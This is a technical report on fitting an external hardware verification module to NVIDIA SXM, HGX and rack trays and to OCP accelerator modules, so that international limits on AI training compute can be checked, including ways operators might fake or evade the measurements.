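# How differing AI accelerator boards and server management interfaces limit a universal verification module

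## What an external verification module needs from a server

An external verification module is a device, separate from an AI chip, that gathers evidence about the chip's work and signs that evidence for another party. Researchers have proposed using such devices to check international agreements on AI, such as a ban on training models above a certain size. Two states that sign such an agreement might use different hardware, one mostly NVIDIA and the other mostly Huawei. Neither would trust the other's chips or the figures those chips report, and each would have to admit monitoring equipment into its own data centres. If one simple device worked on both fleets, experts would have to vet only one design, and neither state could complain that the other had a gentler inspection. But AI servers differ in their boards, connectors, cooling and wiring, and it is unclear whether one device could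 be installed in all of them.

The chip's own security features would give the most detailed evidence, but the chip would then be reporting on its own work. Baker, Kulp and colleagues argue in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) that a rival state may distrust the chip's supply chain, and that chips already in service probably have flaws that nobody can repair. Replacing four million of them, about as many as NVIDIA shipped to data centres in 2023, would cost some $120 billion at $30,000 each. Engineers could instead add separate devices to existing chips, and design those devices to put security ahead of speed. Baker and colleagues suggest a design that is the same for all parties, open source and as simple as possible.

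Drafts of such agreements already rely on hardware of this kind. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) lists retrofitted mechanisms among the ways to verify chip use. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) found off-chip verification in four of the eight proposals they compared, but they leave open whether off-chip measures would cover every chip without its own security features. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) write in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* that any mechanism has to adapt to different chip designs and network layouts.

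### The flexHEG proposal

One detailed design is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) starts from the premise that there is no third party all major powers would trust to inspect their AI programmes, and proposes hardware to fill that role. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes how engineers might build it, in two parts.

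The Guarantee Processor is a small auxiliary processor that takes measurements from the accelerator (a chip built for AI computation), checks them against an agreed rule and signs a certificate of the result. The measurements can stay on the device, so a developer could show that a model took fewer than some number of operations to train without revealing the actual number. The processor needs a reliable clock, a source of random numbers and protected storage for its signing keys, and it should accept new software only when enough of the parties have signed it. It can be slower than the accelerator. Petrie and Aarne would like it to be able to recheck the work of one of the 192 computing units on an NVIDIA Blackwell chip, about half a percent of the total.

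The Secure Enclosure surrounds both the accelerator and the Guarantee Processor. If someone tampers with the enclosure, it either shows evidence of the tampering afterwards or disables the chip immediately.

The scheme depends on a processor that both sides trust. Petrie and Aarne would earn that trust by publishing the design, comparing it with scans of randomly chosen chips, and perhaps running three processors from different makers and taking a majority vote. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, are less hopeful, citing a survey which concluded that no single technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary. Such an adversary might alter the silicon itself or swap a die inside the package, and no later update can undo either. In the paper's own design, each side supplies some of the components,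 and passive fibre splitters let each side check what the other's components send. That suits equipment at the edge of a data centre, but it would be much harder to find room for two sets of components on a crowded accelerator board.

About a third of the 25 design goals that Petrie and Aarne list depend on the shape and wiring of the server. The hardware should fit common server configurations, keep existing interconnects working and support the different accelerators that leading developers use. It should suit both air and liquid cooling without adding much thermal resistance, which is demanding because one NVIDIA B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts. It should also draw little power, barely slow the links between chips and leave the accelerators about as reliable as before. Engineers should be able to integrate it at short notice, in case governments reach a treaty without years of joint preparation.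 Petrie and Aarne guess that a cost increase becomes a significant burden at 1–2% in ordinary circumstances, 5% where regulation requires the hardware and 20% where it has high-level backing.

These goals conflict with the need for good evidence. A device close to the chip can access the best data but has to match that chip's board, while a device further away fits more servers but can access less data.

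### From the accelerator to the rack

Stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) sit right beside the accelerator chip and hold the model's weights and intermediate results. The chip and its memory sit on an accelerator module, a small board that plugs flat onto a larger one, the baseboard. The baseboard usually holds eight modules. It powers them and connects them through scale-up links, which are very fast direct connections such as NVIDIA's NVLink.

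The baseboard connects to the host, the part of the server that contains the ordinary processors and sends work to the accelerators. They usually connect over PCI Express (PCIe), the standard bus for expansion cards. Network interface controllers (NICs) connect the server to the data centre's networks. Petrie and Aarne describe a modern site in which a backend network carries traffic between accelerators in different racks and a frontend network leads to storage and the internet. A third network, used only for management, connects to each server's baseboard management controller (BMC), a small always-on computer that turns the server on and off, monitors it and updates it independently of its main processors. Servers share a rack, which supplies them with power and, in newer designs, cooling liquid.

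Some machines merge these layers. NVIDIA's GB200 NVL72 is a rack of 72 Blackwell accelerators. Each of its compute trays contains two boards, and each board carries two accelerators, a host processor and two NICs. The scale-up links run from the tray to switches elsewhere in the rack. The system has no eight-module baseboard, so a device designed around one would have nothing to plug into.

### Data path and management path

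Such a server has two sets of links. The data path carries the AI workload's data and instructions. It connects accelerators to memory, to each other and to the host, and leaves the server through the NIC. The management path carries sensor readings, firmware updates and control commands to and from the BMC at far lower speeds.

The strongest version of flexHEG puts the Guarantee Processor on the data path, in a position that Petrie and Aarne call an Interlock. If all data and instructions have to pass through the Interlock, it can record and block them. It can also treat the accelerator as a black box, so its designers need to know less about each chip, which matters for a device meant to work with several makers' chips.

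The difficulty is keeping up with the chip's traffic. An NVIDIA H100 exchanges about 3 terabytes a second with its memory, 900 gigabytes a second over NVLink and 128 gigabytes a second over PCIe. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting and authenticating this traffic would take roughly 75 operations per byte. NVLink traffic would therefore need 900 × 10⁹ × 75, or about 7 × 10¹³, operations a second, some 3% of the H100's peak of 1.98 × 10¹⁵. The same calculation gives 11% for memory traffic and 0.5% for PCIe. These figures cover only cryptography. Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the performance loss from passing all of a chip's traffic through a second processor is still an open engineering question.

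A module on the management path avoids these requirements, and operators could install or replace it with little disruption to the workload. But it depends on readings that other components relay, and Petrie and Aarne warn that an attacker may find those readings easier to fake.

### Four questions for each attachment point

Any place where a module might attach, on any maker's hardware, raises the same four questions.

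1. **Does the module fit mechanically?** It needs space, a connector, and a position that does not obstruct air or coolant. Numbers matter as well. Baker and colleagues think that tight accounting may take one device for every accelerator, which means millions of them, whereas one per rack would do if the parties accept larger errors.
2. **Is there power for it?** The connector has to supply enough, and the server has to have it to spare. A module that goes dark with the server also leaves a gap in its record, unless it has a battery.
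3. **Which signals does it reach, and at what speed?** A connector may lead to the data path, or only to temperatures and fan speeds.
4. **Could the operator remove it or feed it false readings?** Under a treaty the operator may be a state, and Petrie and Aarne allow for covert efforts by hundreds of specialists, some of whom may have helped to design the device. Existing products offer limited help, since, according to the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), the threat models of commercial accelerators exclude physical attacks. Perfect protection is not necessary, though. For verification it is enough that nobody can tamper with a large number of devices unnoticed.

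### What a module could measure

| Measurement | Where a module could read it | Claim it could support |
|---|---|---|
| Power draw | Cables and feeds outside the chip | What kind of work ran; a loose upper limit on hidden computation |
| Performance counters | The chip's own registers, through driver or management software | What kind of work ran, and how many operations, if the readings are genuine |
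| Instructions | The link from host to accelerator | Which operations the host ordered |
| Memory contents | HBM, by direct access over PCIe | The model's architecture; snapshots for a later audit |
| Network traffic | Scale-up links, NICs or network fibre | Which accelerators worked together; whether the traffic matches the declared work |

Every accelerator draws current, so power measurements should carry over best between makers. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cable of a single NVIDIA H200 and recorded 930 five-second traces from 17 language models and 25 non-AI programs. Their classifier distinguished training, inference (running a finished model) and other computation with 97% accuracy on models absent from its training data. They then disguised training as inference in four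 ways, which reduced training speed by 28–69%. For each disguise, they tested a detector trained only on the other three. It caught at least 99% of the traces for three of the disguises. For the fourth, which inserts small weight updates into ordinary inference, it caught 48–88%, and adding a rule that looks for the brief power dip of each update raised this to 98% or more. These results all come from one card, and nobody has yet shown that the classifier would work on an AMD or Huawei chip. At the scale of a data centre, *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) reports that an external meter can detect synchronous training inside a declared inference workload, in most cases within a day.

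Power is a much poorer guide to how much computation ran. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, write a chip's power as

P(t) = r(t)F(t) + P₀(t),

where F is the rate of operations, r the energy that each operation takes and P₀ everything else, such as idle draw and cooling. A meter gives only P. The operator can lower r through the choice of number format, voltage and even the values to be multiplied, and spend the saved energy on undeclared work. Kimpson and colleagues calculate β, the largest amount of hidden computation that a power trace cannot rule out, as a share of what the machine could do at full capacity in the declared number format. On NVIDIA A100s β is 1.16 in the worst case. It can exceed 1 because hidden work may use a faster format than the declared work. That worst case may not be achievable in practice, but an actual evasion schedule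 hid at least 0.41. Only under the tightest conditions, which include re-running the declared work at an observed operating point, does β fall to 0.059. The two uses of power also call for different sensors: the probe on the H200 does not register steady current, so it could not have measured total energy at all.

Counters are easier to read but also easier to fake. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) reports 98.2% accuracy in separating training from all other workloads, using nine readings taken once a second. NVIDIA chips already provide these readings, which include temperature, clock speed and memory use. When an operator controls the machine, the result holds only if a hardware mechanism protects the readings. Otherwise, the operator could replay readings from a permitted job while running a forbidden one. Ansari notes that the manufacturers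 designed such counters for debugging. Classifiers trained on a single consumer card also often fell below 50% accuracy on data-centre chips, even though all the cards and chips were NVIDIA products.

Instructions and memory contents would reveal far more. A record of instructions is useful only if the accelerator executes the instructions it receives, and a state that distrusts the chip may not accept that it does. Petrie and Aarne suggest that a module could store hashes (short digital fingerprints) of memory snapshots taken at random moments, and the developer would later have to produce matching data. NVIDIA lets third-party devices read HBM directly, but the reads pass through several components that a sophisticated attacker might subvert, and NVIDIA's current confidential-computing mode blocks them.

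The location of a network tap determines what the captured traffic can prove. To capture everything that passes between accelerators, engineers would have to modify proprietary hardware right next to the chips, according to Baker and colleagues, and a verifier cannot use encrypted traffic without the keys. Cankaya and colleagues instead hash everything that enters or leaves the data centre. An auditor then demands the data behind randomly chosen hashes; 3,200 such checks would have a 96% chance of exposing misreporting of one record in a thousand. This supports the claim that the results of undeclared work did not leave the site, which is weaker than the claim that no such work took place. Results could still leave undetected in the models' ordinary output. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that, in the worst case, a cluster of 200,000 GPUs could hide 40 megabits a second this way, enough to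 smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days.

A module on the data path could use traffic to support a claim about the total computation behind a model. In Petrie and Aarne's scheme, each Interlock logs its own accelerator's operations and attaches the log to all data it sends. The receiving Interlock adds any new sources to its own log and keeps the higher count for sources already there. Suppose one accelerator performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to a second, which performs 1,000 more and sends it back. Separate entries give the correct total of 3,000, whereas a single running total would count the first 2,000 twice and give 5,000. For a million accelerators, the log takes up about 30 megabytes. The count for each accelerator still has to come from counters, instructions or power, each of which has weaknesses. Data from outside the cluster needs an audited explanation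 or a long delay, because an operator could otherwise bring in the results of an earlier run as training data and restart the count from zero.

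## NVIDIA's SXM modules, HGX baseboards and rack trays

NVIDIA's data-centre accelerators are mainly used in two kinds of machine: servers with eight removable modules on a baseboard, and racks of trays such as the GB200 NVL72. NVIDIA has published some of both designs, mostly the outer mechanical and electrical parts. An outsider who wants to attach a verification module therefore has more published information about the edges of these machines than about the areas near the chips.

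### The SXM socket

SXM (Server PCI Express Module) is NVIDIA's proprietary format for accelerator modules. A heat sink or cold plate covers each module, and PCIe, NVLink and power reach it through the socket underneath. An ordinary expansion card stands upright in a slot and usually takes most of its power through a cable. Gargiulo and Kulp could clamp their current probe around the cable of a single H200, but this method doesn't work on an SXM module because its power comes through the socket.

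The socket has changed with almost every generation of chip. The P100 of 2016 drew 300 watts and exchanged 160 gigabytes a second over NVLink. The H100 of 2022 uses the fifth version of the socket, draws up to 700 watts and exchanges 900 gigabytes a second. NVIDIA lists 3,600 gigabytes a second for Rubin, the current generation. Each version takes only particular models, so a device that fits between module and socket (an interposer) would need a new design about every two years.

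An interposer could act as Petrie and Aarne's Interlock for all traffic except the traffic between the chip and its high-bandwidth memory, which never leaves the module.

To build a verification module for the SXM socket, engineers would need to know what each contact in the socket does. NVIDIA's public *HGX Form Factor Specification* (Norton and Ober, 2022) describes the outside of the baseboard that holds the modules but gives no drawing or pin list for the socket. For further guidance, it refers readers to NVIDIA's platform design guide and to files on NVIDIA's partner portal, which are not part of the specification.

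A determined team could work out what each contact does by measurement, but the interposer would still lift the module by a few millimetres, so the heat sink, cold plate and screws might no longer fit. It would also put a second connector in the path of signals that can tolerate little further loss.

In late 2024 the industry analysis firm SemiAnalysis reported that NVIDIA's coming GB300 rack system would carry its accelerators on a removable "SXM Puck". NVIDIA later dropped that board, Cordelia, and went back to Bianca, the board used in the GB200. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GB200 production ramps up after suppliers tackle AI server overheating*, citing the Financial Times, mentions two suppliers who had trouble installing the new board, and adds that operators would now be unable to replace individual accelerators. According to Wccftech, the investment bank KeyBanc blamed signal loss in the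 SXM-based design. These accounts come from suppliers and analysts, and NVIDIA may have had other reasons for dropping the board. But if a connector caused trouble for NVIDIA, which designed both sides of it, a third party's interposer would probably cause more.

With NVIDIA's help, the interposer's signals and fit would be ordinary engineering problems. Power would not be an obstacle either, because the accelerator's whole supply passes through the socket. But a state that distrusts NVIDIA's chips has little reason to trust an interposer that depends on NVIDIA's drawings, and perhaps on its engineers. The interposer would also be easy to remove. Norton and Ober count four screws for each of the eight modules and expect technicians to undo them when they return a faulty module. The interposer would therefore need its own tamper protection, and a data centre would need an interposer for every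 accelerator.

### The edge of the HGX baseboard

HGX is NVIDIA's baseboard for SXM modules. In 2022 NVIDIA gave the specification for its H100 version to the Open Compute Project (OCP), an industry body that publishes shared hardware designs. The document is a first draft with some blank sections, but it gives precise figures for the outside of the board.

| Feature | HGX baseboard for H100 |
|---|---|
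| Accelerators | Eight SXM modules of the Hopper generation |
| Size | 553.0 × 416.0 × 153.2 mm (565.4 mm long with connectors) |
| Weight | About 31.8 kg |
| Power | Up to 6,860 W, with accelerators of up to 700 W each |
| Input voltage | Nominally 48–54 V; never outside 40.0–59.5 V |
| Links from host to accelerators | Eight PCIe 5.0 x16 |
| Link to the NVLink switches | One PCIe 4.0 x2 |
| Management interface | Two I2C buses, one PCIe 2.0 x1 link, one USB 2.0 link |

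"x16" means that a link has 16 lanes, and I2C is a two-wire bus that devices use for sensor readings and settings. The Open Compute Project's (OCP's) *NVIDIA Contributes H100 Tensor Core-based HGX Baseboard Physical Spec* adds that the package contains drawings and a map of the pins at the board's edge. OCP also planned to make its own baseboard standard, UBB 2.0, as similar to HGX as it could.

An engineer can therefore design a device for this edge without knowing anything about the SXM socket, because the baseboard translates between the two. The signals at the edge are ordinary PCIe, I2C or USB, on connectors that NVIDIA identifies by part number.

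However, a device at the edge of the baseboard could observe only part of each module's traffic. All the board's connectors are on one side, and none of them carries NVLink, which the eight accelerators use to exchange data through four switch chips on the board. An H100 exchanges only 128 gigabytes a second over PCIe, so the device could observe at most about an eighth of what passes in and out of the module. It could record the instructions and data that the host sends, unless they are encrypted, but it could not follow the exchanges among the accelerators, which make up much of the traffic when they train a model together.

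Data that the accelerators on the H100 board send to other servers must cross the PCIe connectors, because the board has no other data outlet. A device at the board's edge could therefore put an upper bound on how much data the eight accelerators exchanged with the rest of a cluster. The newer HGX B300 has NICs on the baseboard itself, so the same device would miss the network traffic there.

Handling the PCIe traffic is demanding but plausible. Petrie and Aarne estimate 75 operations per byte, so encrypting and authenticating all eight links would take 8 × 128 × 10⁹ × 75, or about 7.7 × 10¹³, operations a second. This is slightly more than their method gives for the NVLink traffic of a single H100, so one device at the edge could cover eight accelerators with about as much computation as an interposer would need for one.

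A much simpler device could use only the management interface. An I2C bus at the permitted 400 kHz carries at most about 50 kilobytes a second, and the PCIe 2.0 link carries about 500 megabytes a second in each direction. Even the I2C bus could carry the nine readings a second that Rahman and Tajdari's classifier takes from an accelerator. Norton and Ober's two-sentence section on hardware management does not list any readings, so it is unclear whether the interface provides the ones the classifier needs. The USB link leads to the HMC, NVIDIA's management controller on the baseboard, so a verification module would receive only what the HMC reports.

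The edge also carries reset signals. By default, a single pin resets every device on the board. In an alternative setting, one pin resets four of the accelerators, a second resets the other four, and a third resets the NVLink switches. A verification module wired to these pins could interrupt a forbidden job without touching the data path, but it could not reset just one accelerator.

Fitting the device is harder than reading the pins. NVIDIA fixes the baseboard's side of the connection, while each server maker designs the chassis and the board or cables on the other side. In a finished server, the two sides are already joined, with no room for a device between them. A retrofit on the data path would have to replace the maker's board or cables, so each server model would need its own version. A device that reads only the management signals could be much smaller, but it would still have to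 tap into the maker's wiring.

The board has plenty of power for a verification module, since one that draws 10 watts would add less than 0.2% to the board's maximum. The connectors in the specification carry about 54 volts, with no separate low-voltage supply for accessories, so the module would need a converter. It would also need a battery if it has to keep recording when the server is off.

But the operator owns everything on the host's side of the connectors. It could bypass the device with a new cable, or place something that imitates the baseboard in front of it. The connectors survive 200 insertions, so the operator could reconnect them many times. Seals, inspections and a cryptographic check that the HMC is genuine would help, but the check again depends on keys and firmware from NVIDIA.

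NVIDIA's HGX B200, HGX B300 and HGX Rubin NVL8 keep this general arrangement, with eight SXM modules on one baseboard, but the electrical limits have changed. ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Rack and More in the Pegatron booth* describes an HGX B300 server with accelerators of up to 1,100 watts. Eight of those need up to 8,800 watts, well above the 2022 limit for the entire board. For Rubin, NVIDIA offers either its own Vera processor or a conventional x86 processor as the host. ServeTheHome saw a Vera host board with the high-density connectors common on HGX platforms, which hints that the connectors have stayed similar. Similar connectors may still carry different signals, so a device built to the 2022 pin map would need checking against each later board.

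### From the Blackwell trays to Vera Rubin

An edge device for HGX would not cover a large share of deployed accelerators. *Vera Rubin* (Chu, Patel and Nishball, 2026) reports that most Blackwell accelerators went into rack systems like the GB200 NVL72, which has 18 compute trays and nine NVLink switch trays. The GB200's Bianca board integrates the accelerators with a Grace host processor, its memory and the power circuitry. The GB300 kept this arrangement after NVIDIA dropped the Cordelia design, and slides in *Case Study* (Norton, 2025) show the same layout for the GB200 and GB300.

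Each Vera Rubin NVL72 tray still has two processor boards, now called Strata. Each board carries two Rubin accelerators and a Vera processor under a single cold plate. The processor's memory is removable, but the accelerators are not on SXM modules. A customer who wants removable Rubin accelerators has to buy the HGX version.

| System | Part that carries the accelerators | Accelerators on that part | NVLink per accelerator |
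|---|---|---|---|
| HGX H100 | SXM module | 1 | 0.9 TB/s |
| HGX B200, HGX B300 | SXM module | 1 | 1.8 TB/s |
| GB200 NVL72, GB300 NVL72 | Bianca board | 2 | 1.8 TB/s |
| HGX Rubin NVL8 | SXM module | 1 | 3.6 TB/s |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | Strata board | 2 | 3.6 TB/s |

The change of layout also affects which traffic an outsider can reach. On an HGX board, the host's instructions cross a connector and NVLink traffic stays inside. In an NVL72 tray, the host processor sits beside the accelerators and reaches them over NVLink-C2C, a chip-to-chip link that never leaves the board, while NVLink traffic leaves through the back of the tray to the switches.

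Tapping NVLink at the back of the rack would show which accelerators worked together, but there is hardly room for a tap. In the GB200 rack, four cartridges with more than 5,000 copper cables connect the trays to the switches, and NVIDIA had to reinforce the frame to withstand about 6,000 pounds of force when the parts connect. NVIDIA has published the cartridges' dimensions and mounting positions, which are enough to build a compatible rack but not to interpret the signals.

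Tapping is even harder on Rubin. According to Chu and colleagues, NVIDIA doubled the speed without adding cables by sending data both ways at once over the same pair of wires. If one end transmits a signal *a* and the other *b*, the wires carry *a* + *b*. The first end subtracts its own signal, *a*, to recover *b*. A tap in the middle has no separate copy of either signal, so it would have to separate them some other way. The subtraction also needs such precise timing that slight delays can break the link, so any inserted device would have to disturb the signal very little.

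Customers have more freedom at the front of a GB200 or GB300 tray, where three segments can hold their own management boards, NICs and storage. The trays follow MGX, NVIDIA's scheme for building servers out of interchangeable blocks. Mujtaba (2025) explains in *NVIDIA Dives Into Technical Details of Its Blackwell GB200 & GB300* that NVIDIA adopted MGX because every small change for one customer used to affect the whole system.

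Meta has used that freedom extensively. *Meta's Catalina Platform (NVL72)* (Arnold and Bowman, 2025) describes a version that spreads the 72 accelerators over two racks and pairs each with its own Grace processor. Meta left out NVIDIA's management board and put the BMC on its own control card. It also redesigned the power distribution board so that the fans, the BMC and one network card stay on when the rest of the tray is off. A verification module on that standby supply could keep recording through such a shutdown. However, Meta had NVIDIA's cooperation and buys on a scale that few others can match. The tray can therefore accept other companies' boards, and two NVL72 systems may have different ones.

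Vera Rubin allows less customization. Its tray consists of two Strata boards, four network boards, a power board, a BlueField-4 board (a network card with its own processor), a group of management cards, and a midplane, the upright circuit board that joins them. Chu and colleagues write that customers may substitute their own designs only for the power board, the BlueField-4 board and the management cards, and that these must keep the shape that fits NVIDIA's connectors. The tray has no fans, so a verification module would need contact with a cold plate. The easiest place for the module would be on one of the three replaceable boards. One module per tray would mean 18 per rack, or one for every four accelerators.

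A verification module's access depends on which board it shares. A management card gets readings and control signals, and NVL72 uses a slightly smaller version of the standard control card. The BlueField-4 position is closer to the workload. BlueField-4 carries storage and internet traffic, and it can also configure and monitor the eight network cards that link the tray to other racks. A verification module in its place might do the same, but only with NVIDIA's software support. Neither position gives access to NVLink or to the link between the processor and the accelerators.

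Accelerator power has also become harder to measure. In the GB200 tray, the power board at the front converts the rack's supply to 12 volts and feeds all the other boards, including those with the accelerators. A sensor on it could measure their consumption, and Meta has already built its own version of this board. In Vera Rubin, 50-volt power goes straight to each Strata board, and the power board feeds only the modules at the front. Customers may still redesign the power board, but it no longer carries the current that a verifier most wants to measure. A sensor would have to go on the internal conductors behind it, and would measure only the combined power of two accelerators and a host processor, which share 4,800 watts and shift power among themselves as the work changes.

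A module at the front has a reliable 12-volt supply, but the operator could easily interfere with it. Large cloud companies usually design these management boards themselves, and under a treaty they could be the parties under inspection. They would control the firmware that passes readings to the verification module, and they could pull out the tray during normal maintenance. An independent board with its own seal would be safer than a chip on the operator's board, but in Vera Rubin it would have to take the place of something the operator uses.

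NVIDIA's publications make the outer parts of the design easier to work with. NVIDIA (2024) described its GB200 contribution as covering the rack, the mechanical design of the trays, the cooling requirements and the space for the NVLink cartridges. *Nvidia tackles AI factory scaling bottlenecks with open rack designs* (Dotson, 2026) reports that NVIDIA added the main Vera Rubin rack and compute-tray designs on 12 October 2026. These designs belong to version 1.2 of MGX. The Chinese trade publication 电子产品世界 lists that version's contents as configurable bays for network and other connections, fanless trays, cooling connectors that engage as the tray slides in, and a 5,000-amp power rail for racks of up to 250 kilowatts. The list does not include the Strata board's circuitry.

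With these documents, an independent group could design a module that fits a Vera Rubin tray and draws power from it. The next racks may need a different module design. NVIDIA is preparing a rack called Kyber for its Rubin Ultra chips, to run in data centres that distribute power at 800 volts.

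## The OCP Accelerator Module and its baseboard

AMD, Intel and several Chinese companies build accelerators in the OCP Accelerator Module (OAM) format, an open alternative to SXM. OCP publishes drawings of the module and a description of every pin, so an engineer could design a verification module for an OAM socket without any chipmaker's help. If the companies follow the format closely, one design might even fit all of their OAM hardware.

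### What the format fixes

Facebook wanted servers that could take many kinds of accelerator with little redesign. Facebook's *Sharing a common form factor for accelerator modules* describes accelerators in many shapes, some with unique sockets, which led engineers to build whole systems around one or two products. Ordinary expansion cards did not solve this problem because they lose too much signal between the chips, and the cables that join several cards obstruct cooling air.

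Engineers from Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu wrote the first version of the module specification, which OCP announced in March 2019. Zhao, Jin and colleagues thank Intel and AMD in *OCP Accelerator Module Design Specification v1.0* for help with the engineering analysis. A specification for the matching Universal Baseboard (UBB) followed in June 2020, according to the Open Compute Project. The table compares the first version with the Open Compute Project's *OCP Accelerator Module (OAM) Design Specification v1.5* of 2022 and *OAI-OAM Base Specification r2.0 v0.75* of March 2023.

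| Feature | OAM 1.0 | OAM 1.5 | OAM 2.0 (release 0.75) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Module size | 102 × 165 mm | 102 × 165 mm | 102 × 170 mm |
| Distance between the two connectors | 102 mm | 102 mm | 107 mm |
| Gap between module and baseboard | 5 mm | 5 mm | 5 or 8 mm |
| Main supply | 44–59.5 V, up to 700 W | 44–59.5 V, up to 700 W | 44–59.5 V, up to 1,000 W |
| Low-power option | 11–13.2 V, up to 350 W | 11–13.2 V, up to 350 W | From 40 V, below 450 W |
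| Links to the host | One or two x16, such as PCIe 3–5 | One or two x16, such as PCIe 3–5 | One or two x16, such as PCIe 5–6 |
| Links to other accelerators | Up to 7, with up to 16–20 lanes each | Up to 7, with up to 16–20 lanes each | Up to 7, with up to 16 lanes each |

The accelerator sits on top of the module, and two 688-pin connectors sit underneath. In version 2.0, one connector carries the host link, three links to other accelerators and most of the management signals. The other carries up to four more links, and both connectors supply power. Each lane needs one pair of wires in each direction, so eight 16-lane links use 8 × 16 × 2 = 256 pairs.

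Each module must have two management interfaces: a two-wire bus for sensor readings and commands, and JTAG, a port engineers use to debug chips. Makers may add a serial port, a second JTAG port and a second two-wire bus. Other pins reset the accelerator or signal it to reduce its power.

The longer module of version 2.0 is incompatible with earlier boards because its connectors are 5 mm further apart and the connector housings can correct a misalignment of only 0.76 mm. Intel (2025) lists Gaudi 2 with an OAM 1.1 baseboard and Gaudi 3 with an OAM 2.0 baseboard, so a verification device for the socket would need at least two versions even if it served only Intel's accelerators.

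### What each maker decides

OAM fixes the position of the links but not the protocols they use. The host link may use PCIe or another protocol, and the maker chooses the protocol for the links between accelerators. The seventh of those links can connect to another accelerator, serve as a second host link or have a function specific to one maker.

The management rules are stricter but also leave gaps. A controller should be able to discover a module's sensors through standard protocols and read its voltage, current, power and temperature. The Open Compute Project recommends an accuracy of 2% for electrical readings and 3 °C for temperature. It does not ask for the clock speeds and memory use that Rahman and Tajdari's classifier also needs. The overall "health status" can mean something different for each maker, six data fields are open for custom entries, and 15 optional test pins have no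 set function. The signal voltage on some management pins also varies from 1.2 to 3.3 volts, but the module supplies this voltage on a separate pin, so an adapter could adjust to it.

Each maker also writes its own firmware. A module must check the firmware's signature before running it, which protects against outsiders but not against the maker. Attestation, a cryptographic proof of which firmware is running, is recommended but not required.

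AMD's Instinct and Intel's Gaudi accelerators both comply with OAM but can still differ greatly. Intel (2023) advertised Gaudi 2's compliance as a way to give customers a choice of products, yet Intel and AMD each provide their own baseboard. AMD sells the MI300X with eight modules already joined on an AMD board. Each accelerator connects to the other seven through seven links of 128 gigabytes a second, which use AMD's own protocol, Infinity Fabric.

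Gaudi 3 uses Ethernet instead. Each accelerator has 24 ports of 200 gigabits a second, and Intel gives a total bandwidth of 4.2 terabytes a second between the eight accelerators on its HLB-325 baseboard. That is 150 gigabytes a second for each of the 28 pairs, which is the two-way capacity of three ports. Each accelerator therefore uses 21 ports to reach its seven peers and has three left for traffic to other servers, so the HLB-325 needs network outlets that AMD's board does not.

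OAM has standardized the socket but has not made the accelerators interchangeable. The basic wiring of the two boards is similar, since both connect every accelerator directly to the other seven. A Gaudi 3 module might fit into AMD's board, but it would probably not work there, because the board lacks an outlet for the module's three external ports and AMD's management controller is designed for AMD's modules. OAM has five pins that indicate how the baseboard is wired, but one setting means only that the maker uses some other method.

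### A device between module and baseboard

An interposer for OAM would be easier to design than one for SXM. OAM's pin assignments are public, and the two mating halves of its connector are identical, so the same part could be used on both faces of the interposer. Baseboard designers must keep the area under each module clear, which leaves room for small components below the interposer.

Height is still a problem, because the interposer would lift the accelerator by at least 5 mm plus the thickness of its own board. That would require longer screws, and the heat sink would have to fit under the same lid. In a liquid-cooled server, the pipes would have to reach a higher cold plate. There is no room at the sides either, because OCP's reference design leaves 1 mm between neighbouring modules. Any electronics would have to work in a narrow space with little airflow, beneath an accelerator that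 may give off a kilowatt of heat.

In version 2.0, the socket supplies up to 10 watts at 3.3 volts, which is suitable for small electronics, but the accelerator module draws on the same 10 watts. A 12-volt supply of up to 50 watts is optional, so a universal device could not rely on it. The main supply has far more capacity, but the interposer would need a converter to use it. All three supplies are available only while the server is fully on, so keeping a continuous record would require a battery.

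The main supply could also provide good evidence. All of an accelerator's power comes through the two connectors, so an interposer could measure it with its own sensor. The readings would not depend on the maker's firmware and, unlike those from a sensor in a Vera Rubin tray, would cover a single accelerator. The sensor would need a wide range, because OCP's example allows a module to draw twice its rated power for up to 20 microseconds.

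Even an interposer that measures only power would have to pass all 256 pairs of data wires through without degrading the signals too much. In OCP's worked example, a signal is allowed to lose up to 30 decibels between two accelerators, which leaves at least a thousandth of its power. Each module accounts for 8 decibels of that loss, leaving 14 for the baseboard. Every path between two accelerators would cross two interposers, whose connectors and wiring would use some of the baseboard's 14 decibels. A board with little margin might then stop working at full speed. The interposer could contain chips that receive and resend each signal, but those chips would add heat and would have to support Infinity Fabric on one board and Ethernet on another.

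An interposer that acts as Petrie and Aarne's Interlock would also need a processor fast enough to encrypt and authenticate the module's traffic. An MI300X exchanges up to 128 gigabytes a second with each of its seven peers and another 128 with the host. The total of 1,024 gigabytes a second equals the combined capacity of the eight host links on an HGX board. A processor that could handle this much traffic would be hard to cool in the space under an OAM module.

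A simpler interposer could tap only the management pins. At the preferred speed of 1 MHz, the two-wire bus carries at most about 110 kilobytes a second, which is plenty for sensor readings. JTAG is more useful for verification, because OCP lists dumps of registers and memory among its uses. Through these pins, a verification module could inspect what the accelerator holds without relying on the host. But OCP requires makers to disable such debugging for remote users, and allows it to be turned back on only with physical access or a cryptographic token. The module would also need the maker's cooperation to interpret what it read, and an operator might refuse an outside device that could both read and change the accelerator's memory.

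A verifier could use the same pins to enforce a limit on one accelerator at a time, which the reset pins at the edge of an HGX board do not allow. An OAM interposer could reset a single accelerator or signal it to reduce its power in up to three steps, although the maker decides what each step does.

As with SXM, a data centre would need one interposer for every accelerator, and an operator could remove each interposer with a screwdriver. The connectors survive 100 insertions. Each interposer would need a tamper seal covering both the module above and the baseboard below, and a technician would break the seal when replacing a faulty accelerator.

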